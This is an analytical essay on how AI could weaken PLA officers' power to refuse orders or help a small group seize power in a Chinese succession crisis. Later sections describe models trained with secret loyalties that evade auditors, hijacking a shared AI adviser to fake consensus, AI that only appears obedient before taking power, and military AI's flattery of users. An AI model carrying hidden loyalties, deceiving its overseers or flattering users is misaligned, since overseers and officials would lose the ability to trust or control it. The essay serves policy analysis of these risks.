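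### Who runs the military networks

Until April 2024, the Strategic Support Force handled the army's satellites, cyber operations and information networks. Xi then dissolved it and divided its work among three forces directly under the CMC. The Aerospace Force runs satellites, the Cyberspace Force conducts cyber and electronic warfare, and the Information Support Force runs the communications and data networks that connect headquarters with units.

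The Information Support Force has few if any combat troops, but a commander who lost access to its networks would struggle to send orders or use any AI system hosted off his own premises. In 1976, Ye Jianying arranged for the armed services to be kept quiet by telephone. Anyone who tried that today would need the Information Support Force to keep the lines open.

The reorganization removed a layer of command between Xi and the people who run the networks. Like most of the army, they would have no clear superior if Xi died. Outsiders don't know whether the Information Support Force could cut off a whole theater command's network access, or whether theaters have separate backup systems.

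The army has searched widely for computers to train and run AI. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarizes a study by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, of more than 3,800 military and government purchasing records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of the records list specific AI chips, most often Nvidia's A100, which the US government banned from sale to China in 2022.

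WireScreen may be overstating its case when it presents this as proof that the army has been getting the banned chips. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out that the records don't show whether the chips ever arrived. The army also uses Chinese hardware. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters found demand for Huawei chips among PLA affiliates, and some use of them, but could not verify all the purchase notices it had heard about.

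The largest contract in WireScreen's study is for a cluster of 474 linked computers at the National University of Defense Technology, at a cost of about $55 million. If each computer held eight AI chips, a common arrangement, the cluster would have about 3,800. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* quotes an Nvidia spokesman as saying that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000. Nvidia has an interest in making the army's purchases look small, and secret purchases would not appear in public records. A few thousand chips are enough to run many copies of a good model, but far too few for the army to compete with the companies that build the best ones.

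The army also rents computing power. Its logistics force agreed to pay a commercial supplier, Paratera, up to about $2.8 million for time on AI chips. Under such a contract the army sends its work to a civilian data center, and the supplier keeps the machines.

### What the companies have

A June 2026 report by CNAS, a Washington research institute, lists China's seven leading AI developers, all of them companies: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. McFaul and Bresnick know of no government laboratory that makes better models. So the engineers who could build the next generation of models mostly work for civilian employers.

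The army also depends on civilian firms to install the models. Of 338 organizations that won AI-related contracts from the PLA, nearly three-quarters were outside the traditional defense industry and reported no state ownership, according to QOSHE. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's CSET, explains that Beijing wants the army and the state arms makers to draw on civilian technology so that they modernize faster.

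For the most part, the party can tell even privately owned companies in China what to do. The leading AI developers also rely on state investment funds and subsidized computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and this reliance gives officials further influence over them. But the party and the government hold this influence, rather than the generals. If the party leadership split, a company's managers would have to choose whom to obey, just as a theater commander would. The army could send soldiers to a company's offices, but it would still need the staff to cooperate.

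### What a copy is worth

Once the army downloads an open-weight model, the developer has no simple way to take it back. The model can run without an internet connection, and a developer such as Zhipu or DeepSeek would not know who was using it. A unit with its own servers and electricity could keep running the model through a political crisis, whatever happened to the developer.

Changing a model is harder than running it, but can still be cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model would take a few thousand dollars of computing. Military engineers can also train a model on their own documents, as the intelligence unit in Beijing did with software code.

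Training a better model to replace an existing one takes far more chips than the army is known to have, along with large amounts of data and people who have done it before. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, takes fewer resources, but the army's engineers would need continued access to a stronger model that somebody else has built. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the army would have to ask the companies for each new version or persuade the party to order them to hand it over.

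How much the army needs the AI companies depends on how long the crisis lasts. The arrests of 1976 took one evening, while the contest between Hua and Deng took a few years. Over a few days or weeks, an old model would do almost everything a new one could, so the army would need at most some technical support from the companies. Over several years, a military leader who relied on old models would fall behind anyone who had the companies' help. Hacking tools would probably lose their value soonest, because people fix the flaws these tools exploit.

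### The police cameras

Most large Chinese cities have dense networks of cameras that can recognize people by their faces or the way they walk. The Ministry of Public Security and local police bureaus run these systems, and they are outside the CMC's command. If a general wanted to follow a rival's car across Beijing, the police would be far better able to do it than any military unit.

The army has tried to connect to some police systems. Probasco and colleagues found a request for visitor registration terminals at military sites that could exchange information with a police network in real time. The terminals would help a guard check who was at the gate, but they would not give the army control of a city's cameras.

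The police are testing DeepSeek for analyzing video, combining case files and advising officers on the street. But Cheung and Lau found that they mostly used it to draft documents, and that local bureaus still depended heavily on manpower. Soldiers who seized a police control room would therefore also need the people who worked there, much as the plotters of 1976 needed editors who could still publish a newspaper.

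The last column of this table is partly inference from who runs each system, since the actual arrangements are mostly secret.

| Asset | Who holds it | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Military drones and robots | The units that operate them | Their operators; higher headquarters only while the machines stay in contact |
| Command and planning aids, many still in development | Headquarters and theater commands | Whoever runs the servers; the Information Support Force if they depend on its networks |
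| Copies of open-weight models on military computers | The unit or institute that installed them | That unit's own staff, but not the developer |
| Cyber and interception tools | Mainly the Cyberspace Force | Its commanders, or the CMC by order |
| Military communications and data networks | The Information Support Force | Its own officers, or the CMC by order |
| Rented computing power | Commercial suppliers such as Paratera | The supplier, or officials who can give it orders |
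| The ability to build better models | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and the other leading developers | Company managers and staff, or the party and government officials they obey |
| City cameras and police databases | The Ministry of Public Security and local police | The police and the civilian leaders above them |

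## Could AI take away officers' power to refuse orders?

AI could weaken officers' power to refuse orders well before it removed that power. With publicly known systems, a CMC chairman could plan an operation with fewer staff officers and might catch a conspiracy earlier. He would still need thousands of willing people to repeat the 1989 crackdown. Machines that could replace those people would greatly strengthen whoever held the chairmanship, but the PLA has not shown any, and its doctrine requires a human commander. Nobody is known to have used AI to stop a mutiny, so any answer is mostly inferred from what the systems can do and how officers have behaved.

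### Why rulers need other people's cooperation

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the general argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has limited what rulers could do.

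Advanced AI could end this dependence. A ruler has to earn people's loyalty and can lose it, but developers could train an AI workforce to obey one person. Strikes and mutinies would then achieve little, because machines could do the work of anyone who refused. This assumes AI that can outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design and strategy, and control robots that fully replace soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that this was far beyond the AI of the time, though many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years.

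They expect people to resist giving one leader that kind of control, but they think the resistance might fail for three reasons. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that military AI obey him. Rules for what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis are hard to write, since different authorities disagree about what is legal. And under the threat of war, a military can deploy a system before anyone has settled those rules. As their main safeguard, they propose that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders should pass through several officials or need the approval of more than one.

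China's chairman responsibility system is close to the opposite of that safeguard. An engineer who built a weapon to obey the chairman alone could say he was following the rules. In Forethought's scenario, a president has to push such a design past critics in the press and the courts, but a Chinese leader would face much less resistance.

### Machines in place of reluctant troops

If some units refused an order or stalled, a leader could send machines to do their part of the job. Other officers would then see that refusing no longer stops the operation and only ends the career of whoever refuses, so fewer of them would try it the next time. Once officers had learned this, the leader might not need to use the machines at all.

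Deng did something similar with soldiers in 1989, when he brought in armies from other regions after the first attempt failed. Machines would also serve as a reserve, but crowds could not talk to them.

The more the drones did by themselves, the fewer chances people would have to refuse orders. If each drone has its own pilot, every pilot can refuse. If one operator directs 80 aircraft, which is roughly what the army has asked suppliers for, the army needs the consent of one person instead of 80. A fully autonomous drone needs someone's consent only when it is launched.

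A leader would not have to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and that a head of state could misuse military purchasing to build a personal guard. In China, the obvious place to start would be the leadership compound. The arrests of 1976 worked because the guards obeyed Wang Dongxing, so a chairman might want some machine guards that could not be won over. Guarding a few buildings is much easier for machines than clearing a city, since the layout is fixed and the system can learn to recognize everyone who belongs there. There is no public evidence that the Central Guard has such a system.

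The cost of robots may not be an obstacle for long. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in early 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots that can carry boxes are still far from being able to handle an angry crowd.

### Finding disloyal officers before they find one another

Xi has a clear motive for monitoring officers. Deccan Herald's *How China's leader lost faith in his generals* reports that he warned at a recent legislative meeting that the military "must never have anyone who harbors a divided heart toward the party." State television had shown about 40 generals in the room a year earlier, but this time there were only a handful. The political commissars who already watch officers for the party have not reassured him either. According to Taylor Fravel in the CSIS essays, the purges have hit the commissars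 of every service and every theater command.

An AI monitoring system would collect data on officers, such as their phone locations, messages, bank transfers and travel. It would learn each officer's normal behavior and flag departures from it. For example, it might flag two generals who had never served together but switched off their phones near the same villa on three evenings. Investigators could then question or transfer one of them before they recruited anyone else.

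A leader gains most by replacing the officers who would refuse an order first. Suppose the ten commanders in the earlier example receive an order that the first would refuse on his own and each of the others would refuse only after everyone before him had. If the leader replaces nobody, all ten refuse. If he replaces the first man with someone who always obeys, nobody refuses, but if he replaces the tenth instead, the other nine still refuse. Replacing one at random would leave an average of 4.5 refusing. A monitoring system could therefore miss most of the discontent in the army and still prevent a mutiny, provided it caught the few men willing to refuse first.

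Monitoring software might weaken officers' power to refuse orders even if it doesn't work. Officers who believe that it reads their messages will stop sounding one another out, so none of them can learn how many others share their doubts.

False alarms would be a serious problem, however, because plotters are rare. If ten of 1,000 senior officers would join a plot, a system that caught nine of them but also flagged 5 percent of the loyal officers would list nine plotters and about 50 innocent men, with nothing to tell them apart. Xi might be willing to remove all of them, but purging that many loyal officers would give the rest less reason to stay loyal.

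Civilian discipline inspectors already use AI in this way against corruption. *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* (Cowhig, 2026) translates an enthusiastic essay by Lü Jingsheng from a nationalist platform. According to the essay, 43 data models in the city of Jingmen flagged more than 3,900 suspicious entries, which produced 85 leads, and investigators in Laixi used a data platform to trace compensation money that a village finance officer had mixed with his own business funds, closing the case in 40 days.

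These systems look for stolen money, not disloyalty. If Thomas Christensen is right that everyone near the top of the army has given, taken or tolerated bribes, a system that traced generals' money would flag nearly all of them. That would give Xi grounds to remove almost any general he already feared, but it wouldn't show him which ones were disloyal.

### Does AI already screen officers' loyalty?

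Claims that AI takes away officers' power to refuse orders are poorly sourced. Many seem to go back to an institute in Hefei that boasted in July 2022 of software to gauge party members' loyalty. *China Boasts of 'Mind-reading' Artificial Intelligence that Supports 'AI-tocracy'* (Huang, 2022) describes the institute's promotional video, in which a man scrolls through party material at a kiosk while the software checks how attentive he is. According to *Loyalty Tests* (Cooperman, 2022), the program supposedly combined facial expressions, brain-wave readings and the skin's electrical conductivity. The institute's post soon disappeared after a public outcry, and the institute did not answer reporters' questions. Even if the software worked as claimed, it measured attention to political lessons, and the announcement did not mention army officers.

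South China Morning Post's *Chinese armed forces use ‘lie detectors’ to ensure loyalty of civilian staff* (2018) reported that the PLA was using lie detectors on civilian recruits. This older case did not involve AI or officers, but Zeng Zhiping, a law professor, told the newspaper that officers could prove their loyalty through service, not just through psychological tests.

People still do the screening that outsiders can see. *Top PLA graft-buster urges more loyalty, ‘political rectification’* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Zhang Shengmin closed a political course for officers, the first of its kind, and said it had sharpened their "ideological transformation". NTD's *Xi Jinping Tightens Loyalty Screen* (2026) quotes an anonymous army insider who says the purge "has run into the problem of how to evaluate loyalty". The story comes from *The Epoch Times*, which is hostile to the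 party, and nobody can check its sources. But it describes personnel and discipline offices struggling with officers' past connections, and it does not mention AI.

The army may have a secret system. Probasco and colleagues conclude from the army's purchasing requests that it seems ready to use AI to greatly expand surveillance. It could aim some of that surveillance at its own officers, but no public evidence shows that it does.

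### The order of May 1989, given today

Suppose a CMC chairman repeated Deng's order, and people in the army were as reluctant as they were then. The entries below are judgments about what the machines could do, because nobody has tried using them this way.

| Whose consent Deng needed | What present systems could take over | What far more capable systems could take over | Who could still refuse |
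|---|---|---|---|
| The general's | Much of the planning and the passing on of orders | Running the operation | Whoever connects the system to the units |
| The commissar's | Drafting talks and recording who received an order | Nearly the whole job, since machines need no persuading | Whoever checks that the machines obey |
| The driver's | Some supply runs and flights | Driving a convoy through a crowd | Engineers who decide how vehicles treat people in the road |
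| The soldier's | Watching, broadcasting and some killing from the air | Clearing streets and making arrests | Operators, armorers and repair crews, until machines do that work too |

The general was already the easiest person for the army to do without. When Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army in 1989, it set out without him. Software that planned routes, fuel and timetables for 15,000 men would make a general's absence matter even less.

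AI might also make a reluctant general willing to obey. Xu feared that his soldiers could not tell good people from bad in a crowd. A commander with software that matched faces to police files might believe, rightly or wrongly, that his soldiers could. Xu also feared that whoever was directly in charge would be blamed, and AI would not ease that fear.

Monitoring probably would not have caught Xu in advance. He had obeyed his earlier orders that spring, and he objected to this one at the meeting where he heard about it, so there was no plot for software to find. Monitoring would have been more useful against the retired generals, because someone had to collect their signatures. It might also have helped keep news of Xu's refusal from getting out that night.

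A commissar can delay an order or help carry it out. Xu's commissar, Wang Fuyi, passed the order on and later blotted out the record of the refusal. An automatic log would have made the refusal harder to hide. But commissars also have to persuade frightened young men to act, and the army still regards this as work for a person. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System*, an article in the army's newspaper describes the ability to reach ordinary soldiers and deal with their concerns as a basic test of a political officer's competence.

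In May 1989, crowds stopped the army convoys largely because the drivers would not run people over. Ordinary self-driving trucks would be even easier to stop, because manufacturers design them to brake for anyone in the road. Someone would have to remove that behavior, and that person would know what the change was for and could refuse to make it or quietly make it badly.

Soldiers are the hardest people to replace with the equipment the army has now. In 1989, men of the 28th Group Army threw their rifles into a moat after residents showed them bloodstained clothes. Drone operators in a room miles away would never have seen the clothes, and there would have been far fewer of them to persuade. So armed drones could probably do much of the killing without the consent of soldiers on the street. But Deng wanted to retake Tiananmen Square, and drones could not take down barricades, lead people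 away or hold an intersection overnight.

### The promise that humans will command

The PLA's official position is that AI will never replace the commander. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in *PLA Daily*, the CMC's newspaper. The number of articles that explicitly gave the human commander the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 in the same years, so the share that gave the commander the final say rose from just under 5 percent to about 6 percent.

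The newspaper's usual reason is that only a human can bear the risks and responsibility of war. Its writers discuss battlefields and chains of command far more than the party, by well over 20 to one in the articles Lim counted. This emphasis is not enough to show that the doctrine exists to protect officers' standing, because the counts come from keyword searches in a paper that prints only what the CMC allows. They show what the institution is willing to say, not what officers privately think. Lim also warns that the army does not separate professional duty from party control, and that an argument in military language can serve a political purpose.

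Other sources show the political purpose more clearly. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, Chen describes a program that researchers at the National Defense University built to act as supreme commander in computer war games. They copied the experience, personality and flaws of human commanders, and they confine the program to a laboratory. Chen connects this confinement to the rule that the party commands the gun, under which only the CMC may mobilize the PLA. A machine that could mobilize troops would threaten the party's monopoly on that power at least as much as it threatened generals' careers. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025), a short essay on a 2020 Chinese military textbook, Mayer finds that the book treats AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, and argues that senior leaders could use AI to watch operations in detail.

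The doctrine protects both party control and officers' standing, and the two normally go together. They could conflict in a dispute over an order, because a commander with the final say over his machines could also refuse an order from the chairman.

Chen describes an arrangement in which drones and robot dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and fire, while humans keep command at headquarters. This protects generals' power to refuse orders much better than soldiers'. A leader planning a crackdown like the one in 1989 could accept that, because the generals' objections caused Deng some embarrassment, while the trouble on the streets delayed him by two weeks.

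Lim argues that Xi is testing the promise by removing the most experienced commanders while spending heavily on systems meant to assist them. Researchers at Georgetown University suggested in March 2026 that China's leaders might look to AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps, and Lim says Xi may be betting on this. The newspaper gives the idea almost no support.

That reading is plausible, but it depends on inferring Xi's intentions from two policies that happen to coincide. He has other reasons for the purges, and he would surely buy military AI even if he trusted every general, because the United States is buying it. The argument is also mainly about competence. A commander who depends on a machine for his plan can still refuse to carry it out, though he might find it harder to call the plan bad if he had never made one without the machine.

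According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Xi and Donald Trump agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement does not settle whether officers could still refuse orders, because Xi could keep it by being the only human involved.

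### The people the chairman would still need

Machines need people to arm, charge, repair and update them. These technicians can also refuse, and more safely than Xu could, because they can report a fault and their superiors may never know whether it was real. There would be far fewer technicians than soldiers, so a leader could vet and pay them more carefully. But he would struggle to replace them quickly. The 38th had a new commander within days, whereas a drone unit that lost the only two people who understood its control software might be unable to fly.

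Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would answer that sufficiently advanced AI could do the maintenance as well. They are probably right about the AI they have in mind, but it would not help a chairman who faces a crisis before he has it. According to CSET's 2024 study *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Chinese defense experts have also doubted that the army can keep its networks secure, maintain communications in a major war or develop AI it can trust.

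Frightened officers would cause a different problem by feeding the systems false data. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* warned in March 2025 that subordinates who hide bad news from Xi may also be supplying the reports that military AI learns from. Lim found some evidence that the army sees part of the problem. *PLA Daily*'s references to fabricated data rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026, and new disciplinary rules warn against "fabricated training results". No article linked such lies to both the purges and the data that military AI depends on. It seems more likely that nobody could publish this connection than that nobody had noticed it.

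Dishonest reporting would damage some AI systems more than others. A system that tracks submarines learns mostly from sensors, so officers' reports hardly affect it. A system that judged loyalty from commissars' assessments, study sessions and written pledges would mainly identify officers who were good at feigning loyalty. Phone and bank records are harder to fake, though officers who knew about the monitoring could pay in cash and talk in person.

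Even with accurate data, the system might produce assessments that matched what the chairman wanted to hear. In June 2026 a *PLA Daily* article called AI's habit of flattering its users a "severe threat" and warned that models can distort assessments and ignore alternatives to confirm a choice the user has already made (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). The article was about war, but the same fault would be at least as harmful in a search for traitors. The system would produce a convincing file on a general the leader already suspected, or reassure him if he thought the army adored him. Better training might reduce the flattery, but people might be afraid to give Xi a model that disagreed with him.

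The people who ran the monitoring could also use it for their own purposes. Cowhig remarks that the results of such systems always depend on who controls the data and sets the criteria for suspicion. In the army, those people would probably be other officers, since the army still polices itself. When Hu Jintao wanted a corrupt general investigated, Xu Caihou protected the man for years. An officer in charge of the software could likewise delete a friend's name or add a rival's.

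He would also have a list of every officer the system had flagged as potentially disloyal to the chairman. Conspirators usually fail to find one another because asking is so dangerous, and no Chinese plotter has ever had such a list. Xi could give the job to civilians in the party's General Office instead, but they would then have the same list.

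## Could officers use AI to choose the ruler, or to rule?

AI could help a few officers choose China's next leader, mainly by letting them control what other officers hear in the first hours of a crisis. Systems like today's would help them much less with ruling, because they would still need to act in the party's name and have the cooperation of companies, police and other commanders. If AI became good enough to replace most soldiers and staff, a small group could do far more, but its members might not be generals. This is inference, since there is no public evidence that any Chinese officer has used AI in a struggle over who leads.

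### The best systems during a vacancy

Forethought warns that access to the strongest AI could shrink to a handful of people. Organizations tend to restrict dangerous tools, such as those for advanced hacking, but a head of state or senior commander can demand an exemption on national security grounds and hide how capable the tools are. Forethought therefore sees a much greater coup risk when one person has a dangerous capability than when many people do.

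In China, such a privilege would naturally belong to the office of the CMC chairman. If Xi had sole use of a very strong system, his aides would probably still have the machines and passwords when he died, and somebody would have to decide to lock them out. For a few days, the aides might know more than the Politburo about where units were and which commanders were wavering. A single service or theater command could have a similar but smaller advantage, for example if it alone had a certain hacking tool.

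Exclusive access to an AI model gives little advantage if other people have something nearly as good. For now they do, because China's leading companies publish strong models that anyone can run. An aide with an excellent plan would still have to get a commander to take his call. The plan might also be flawed, because AI models tend to flatter users, a concern raised in the army's newspaper in June. Flattery would be especially harmful to people who badly wanted to hear that the generals supported them.

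### A system that secretly serves someone else

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it is secretly disposed to serve one person or group against its official owner. Such loyalties are technically plausible. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, developers can already train demonstration versions that auditors miss if they can only question the model.

Forethought thinks company executives are the most likely to build such a loyalty into a model, because they control how it is made, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign power might try too. Few generals could do it themselves, so an officer would depend on a small technical team at a military institute or a supplier, and that team could just as easily make the model loyal to itself. The army often starts from a civilian company's model, so the loyalty might be in place before any military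 inspector saw the system.

Timing is a serious problem for anyone who plans this for a succession. Xi could die tomorrow or in fifteen years, and over fifteen years the army will replace its models many times. Forethought argues that once AI systems build their own successors, each generation could pass the loyalty to the next. But that works only if people have largely stopped supervising AI development, and there is no sign of this in the army's laboratories.

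The defense is integrity, which IAPS's *AI Integrity* defines as nobody having secretly changed a system in ways that could compromise its behavior. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a test in which auditors looked for a goal that researchers had planted in a model. The auditors found it only when they could examine the model's internals and its training data. A published model comes without most of its training data, but the party could order a Chinese company to hand it over, which few other customers could do.

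AI built openly to obey one man would cause trouble too. If engineers had trained guard robots to obey only Xi, someone would have to retrain them when he died, and that person would in effect choose whom the robots obeyed next.

### Which orders are genuine

An officer who receives a strange order in a crisis wants to know whether it came from the office it names, and whether the person in that office has the right to give it. A digital signature can show that a message came from the CMC's duty room and that nobody altered it on the way. After Xi's death, though, the whole dispute could be over whether the man in the duty room works for the rightful chairman, which a signature cannot show.

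AI makes even the first point harder to settle by other means, because a familiar voice on the telephone might be fake. Officers would then rely more on whatever the network marked as authentic. Xi's purges would add to that reliance, since many of the new commanders hardly know one another and have fewer people they trust to call.

The officers who run the networks would therefore gain influence. Most of them belong to the Information Support Force, but *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA* (Yang, 2026) lists separate bureaus for communications and network information inside the Joint Staff Department. That department lost its chief in January 2026, and Lim notes that the post had not been vacant since the Cultural Revolution. In a dispute, network officers could settle the outcome by delivering one claimant's orders at once and holding the other's for verification, without publicly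 backing either one.

It is hard to guess whom they would favor. *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (Takshashila Institution, 2025) records that the Information Support Force has promised to obey "the party Central Committee, the Central Military Commission and Chairman Xi". Normally these three act as one authority. On the night of Xi's death, however, the commission would have only one member left, a general, and the Central Committee's couple of hundred members would be scattered around the country.

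Control of what officers read may matter as much as control of their orders. Forethought imagines an army in which most people use the same AI adviser because it is the best available. A few officers with access to advanced hacking tools take it over and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup already has broad support. In the earlier example of ten commanders, falsely telling each one that the other nine had moved would lead all ten to move, even if none had been willing to go first.

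Older methods would defeat much of this. Units in Beijing are close enough for an officer to drive over and ask, and a second adviser on a separate network might contradict the first. But the commanders would need to become suspicious quickly, because the people in Zhongnanhai might need to deceive them for only an evening.

### Stopping work

Officers and technicians could also refuse to keep systems running. A network unit might report a fault, or the small team that maintains a fleet of drones might find a reason to ground it. A supplier could likewise find a reason to shut off the computers it rents out.

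Officers who control systems a leader needs can at most block him, because they cannot make anyone obey his rival. An outage would mostly help whoever already had guards around the leadership. In 1976 Marshal Ye Jianying wanted the regular army to stay put, and he had to rely on his reputation and phone calls to keep it there. A communications failure could keep distant units in place without a marshal's persuasion, though it might also frighten some commanders into moving.

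Spare equipment, local copies of the software and people who still know how to work by radio and paper would all weaken the threat. Deng's order of May 1989 went out by word of mouth. As the army automates more, fewer people will remember how to work without the software, which will strengthen a technical team's position.

Technical units may gain more by threatening to stop work than by stopping. A weak new leader who depended on a few of them would have to offer them good terms, such as money, promotions or an end to investigations, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

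### 1976 with today's tools

The plotters of 1976 had guards, a pretext and the state broadcaster, and they beat rivals who had high office, newspapers and a militia.

Officers who used AI to choose the ruler, or to rule, would still need guards, since software cannot arrest anyone. The nearest equivalent today to Wang Dongxing, whose guards arrested the Gang of Four in 1976, is Cai Qi, a civilian. If machines ever guarded the leadership compound, Wang's role would fall to whoever could change the list of people the machines let in.

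Officers could use AI to fabricate a more convincing pretext for arresting their rivals. The Shanghai officials who saw the evidence against the Gang of Four thought it was weak, and a forged recording of the four planning a coup might have shaken them more. But officials now know that such forgeries exist, so they might reject a recording whether it was fake or real.

Today's equivalents of the broadcaster include state television, the internet censors, the army's internal networks and any AI adviser that commanders consult. With AI, fewer trusted people could run the propaganda side. Sun Zhongfan and a colleague had to read a newspaper's proofs every night, whereas a language model could check every paper in the country overnight.

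AI could replace some of the helpers, including the people who drafted statements and went through the Central Committee's membership list, but not the most important ones. Hua Guofeng needed Wang because the guards obeyed him, and Ye because the generals respected his war record.

Whether a smaller group would be harder to catch depends on how closely the authorities are watching. Scharping counted 39 people who took part in the 1976 plot or supported it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that everyone who knows about a plot has a 5 percent chance of giving it away, independently of the others:

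| People who know | Chance that each gives it away | Chance that the plot stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 5% | 14% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 15% | 20% |

Cutting the group to ten helps a great deal, but most of that gain disappears if AI monitoring triples the risk from each person, and all of it disappears if that risk reaches about 18 percent. The real figures are unknown, and many of the 39 probably knew only part of the plan, but the two effects clearly work in opposite directions.

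AI monitoring could help a plot if the people who run it joined. The Central Guard Bureau already keeps the top leaders under surveillance, and in 1976 its chief was one of the conspirators. A similar group today could track its rivals' movements and hide its own. AI therefore probably makes a plot easier for people inside the security system and harder for outsiders such as a theater commander. Yang thinks high-ranking officers already fear informants and worry that meeting often will look like forming a clique, so a theater commander would struggle even without AI.

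One old coup technique may work less well when the officers are not in the same room. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, Davidson described plotters who call the top officers together, announce that everyone present has already agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. The Politburo meeting on the night of October 6, 1976, worked in much the same way. Plotters could now send that announcement to every commander's screen, but a commander sitting alone cannot see that his colleagues are keeping quiet too.

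### What the officers would still lack

The army has rivals with their own guns, files and computers. One is the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's intelligence service and secret police and reports to the party's top political-legal body, not to the CMC. In September 2026 its head, Chen Yixin, published a list of six AI risks. He put the threat to "our political security" first and complained that people were using AI to fabricate political rumors (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen was referring to hostile forces, not generals, but a ministry that regards AI-made rumors as a threat to the regime would take an interest in false messages during a succession.

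Officers would also need to act in the party's name. Their authority comes from party committees, commissars and a CMC that the Central Committee appoints, so a general who claimed power for the army would undermine his own right to give orders. In 1976 Ye turned down the party chairmanship when Hua offered it to him. Officers who picked a leader today would almost certainly present him as the party's choice, and they would need some Politburo members to endorse that claim, even if AI wrote the communiqué.

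Governing would be even harder. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power after dissatisfaction had spread through much of society. He expects very powerful AI to make such discontent less of a constraint on rulers. But officers who seized Beijing today would need provincial officials, bankers and engineers to keep working for them, and the army has no software that could do all those jobs.

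Uncertainty about who will win also makes officers slow to commit themselves. AI might reduce this uncertainty. If every commander consulted the same trusted system and it predicted that one claimant would win, they would all back him, and the prediction would come true even if the reasoning behind it was poor. Anyone who could adjust the prediction could then choose the ruler. This would be harder if the commanders used several systems that disagreed, but the army would be more likely to split, which is a drawback for people who fear civil war more than they fear a bad leader.

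### Is it still the army that decides?

Generals, network engineers and drone technicians all belong to the army, but they might want different things. How much this matters depends on how capable the AI is.

Today, AI can speed up planning and help a small group manage information, but the group would still need soldiers to carry out its plans. AI would leave the army about as united or divided as it was before. A claimant who could find a marshal like Ye would still gain more from him than from an AI adviser.

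If machines run by AI replaced most staff and troops, a general's power would depend on his permission to give those machines orders, which an administrator could cancel in a moment. A disputed succession could produce five separate machine armies if each theater command managed its own permissions. If one office in Beijing managed all of them, that office would matter more than the five commanders together. In either case, it would be misleading to treat the army as a single political actor.

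*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that automated militaries could make coups more likely, because people could take over the systems that run them through political subversion, insider access or hacking. Davidson suggests that controlling 10 percent of military systems could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A rule that military AI must do nothing whenever authority is in dispute could therefore help a small group seize power, if it controlled a few systems that ignored the rule.

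Officers would have the most to gain in this second case, because a handful of them could do the work of many thousands. They would also have more to lose, since, as Forethought points out, a new ruler could replace the people who had helped him, even loyal ones. Ye stayed influential after 1976 because Hua still needed him to keep the generals in line. A leader with obedient machines might retire an officer like Ye because he no longer needed him.

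In the most extreme case, one actor has far stronger AI than everybody else, and the army becomes one of its targets. In Forethought's scenarios, such an actor could break into other people's military systems, or design and build new weapons faster than anyone could respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that a country or company at the technological frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance.

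In China that actor is more likely to be a leading AI company, or a party office that took control of one, than the army. The army's largest known cluster has only a few thousand advanced chips, and the army buys its best models from civilians. Generals who expected this could try to seize the company first, but they would have to recognize its lead in time, and its managers would have good reason to hide that lead.

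Forethought adds that if the AI only appeared obedient, a coup could succeed for a while before its leaders lost power to the AI.

### Safeguards in a one-party state

Forethought proposes a long list of safeguards. It says it designed them for democracies, though many of the principles apply more widely. The prospects in this table are judgments about China, not findings from the report.

| Safeguard | What it needs | Prospects in China |
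|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers of military AI | Competing developers | Good: the army already asks for models from several companies |
| Wide sharing of strong AI | Developers who let others use their best models | Fair, while Chinese companies keep publishing theirs |
| More than one official to approve orders to armed machines | A rule that binds people at the top | Fair below the chairman, poor against him |
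| Audits for hidden loyalties | Inspectors with full access and no stake in the result | Fair against officers and companies, poor against the leader |
| A remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI | Agreement on who holds it | Feasible, but the holder gains a veto |
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Law that settles who is in charge | Poor in a vacancy |
| No autonomous weapons against citizens | A leader who gives up the option | Poor: the party relies on the army at home |

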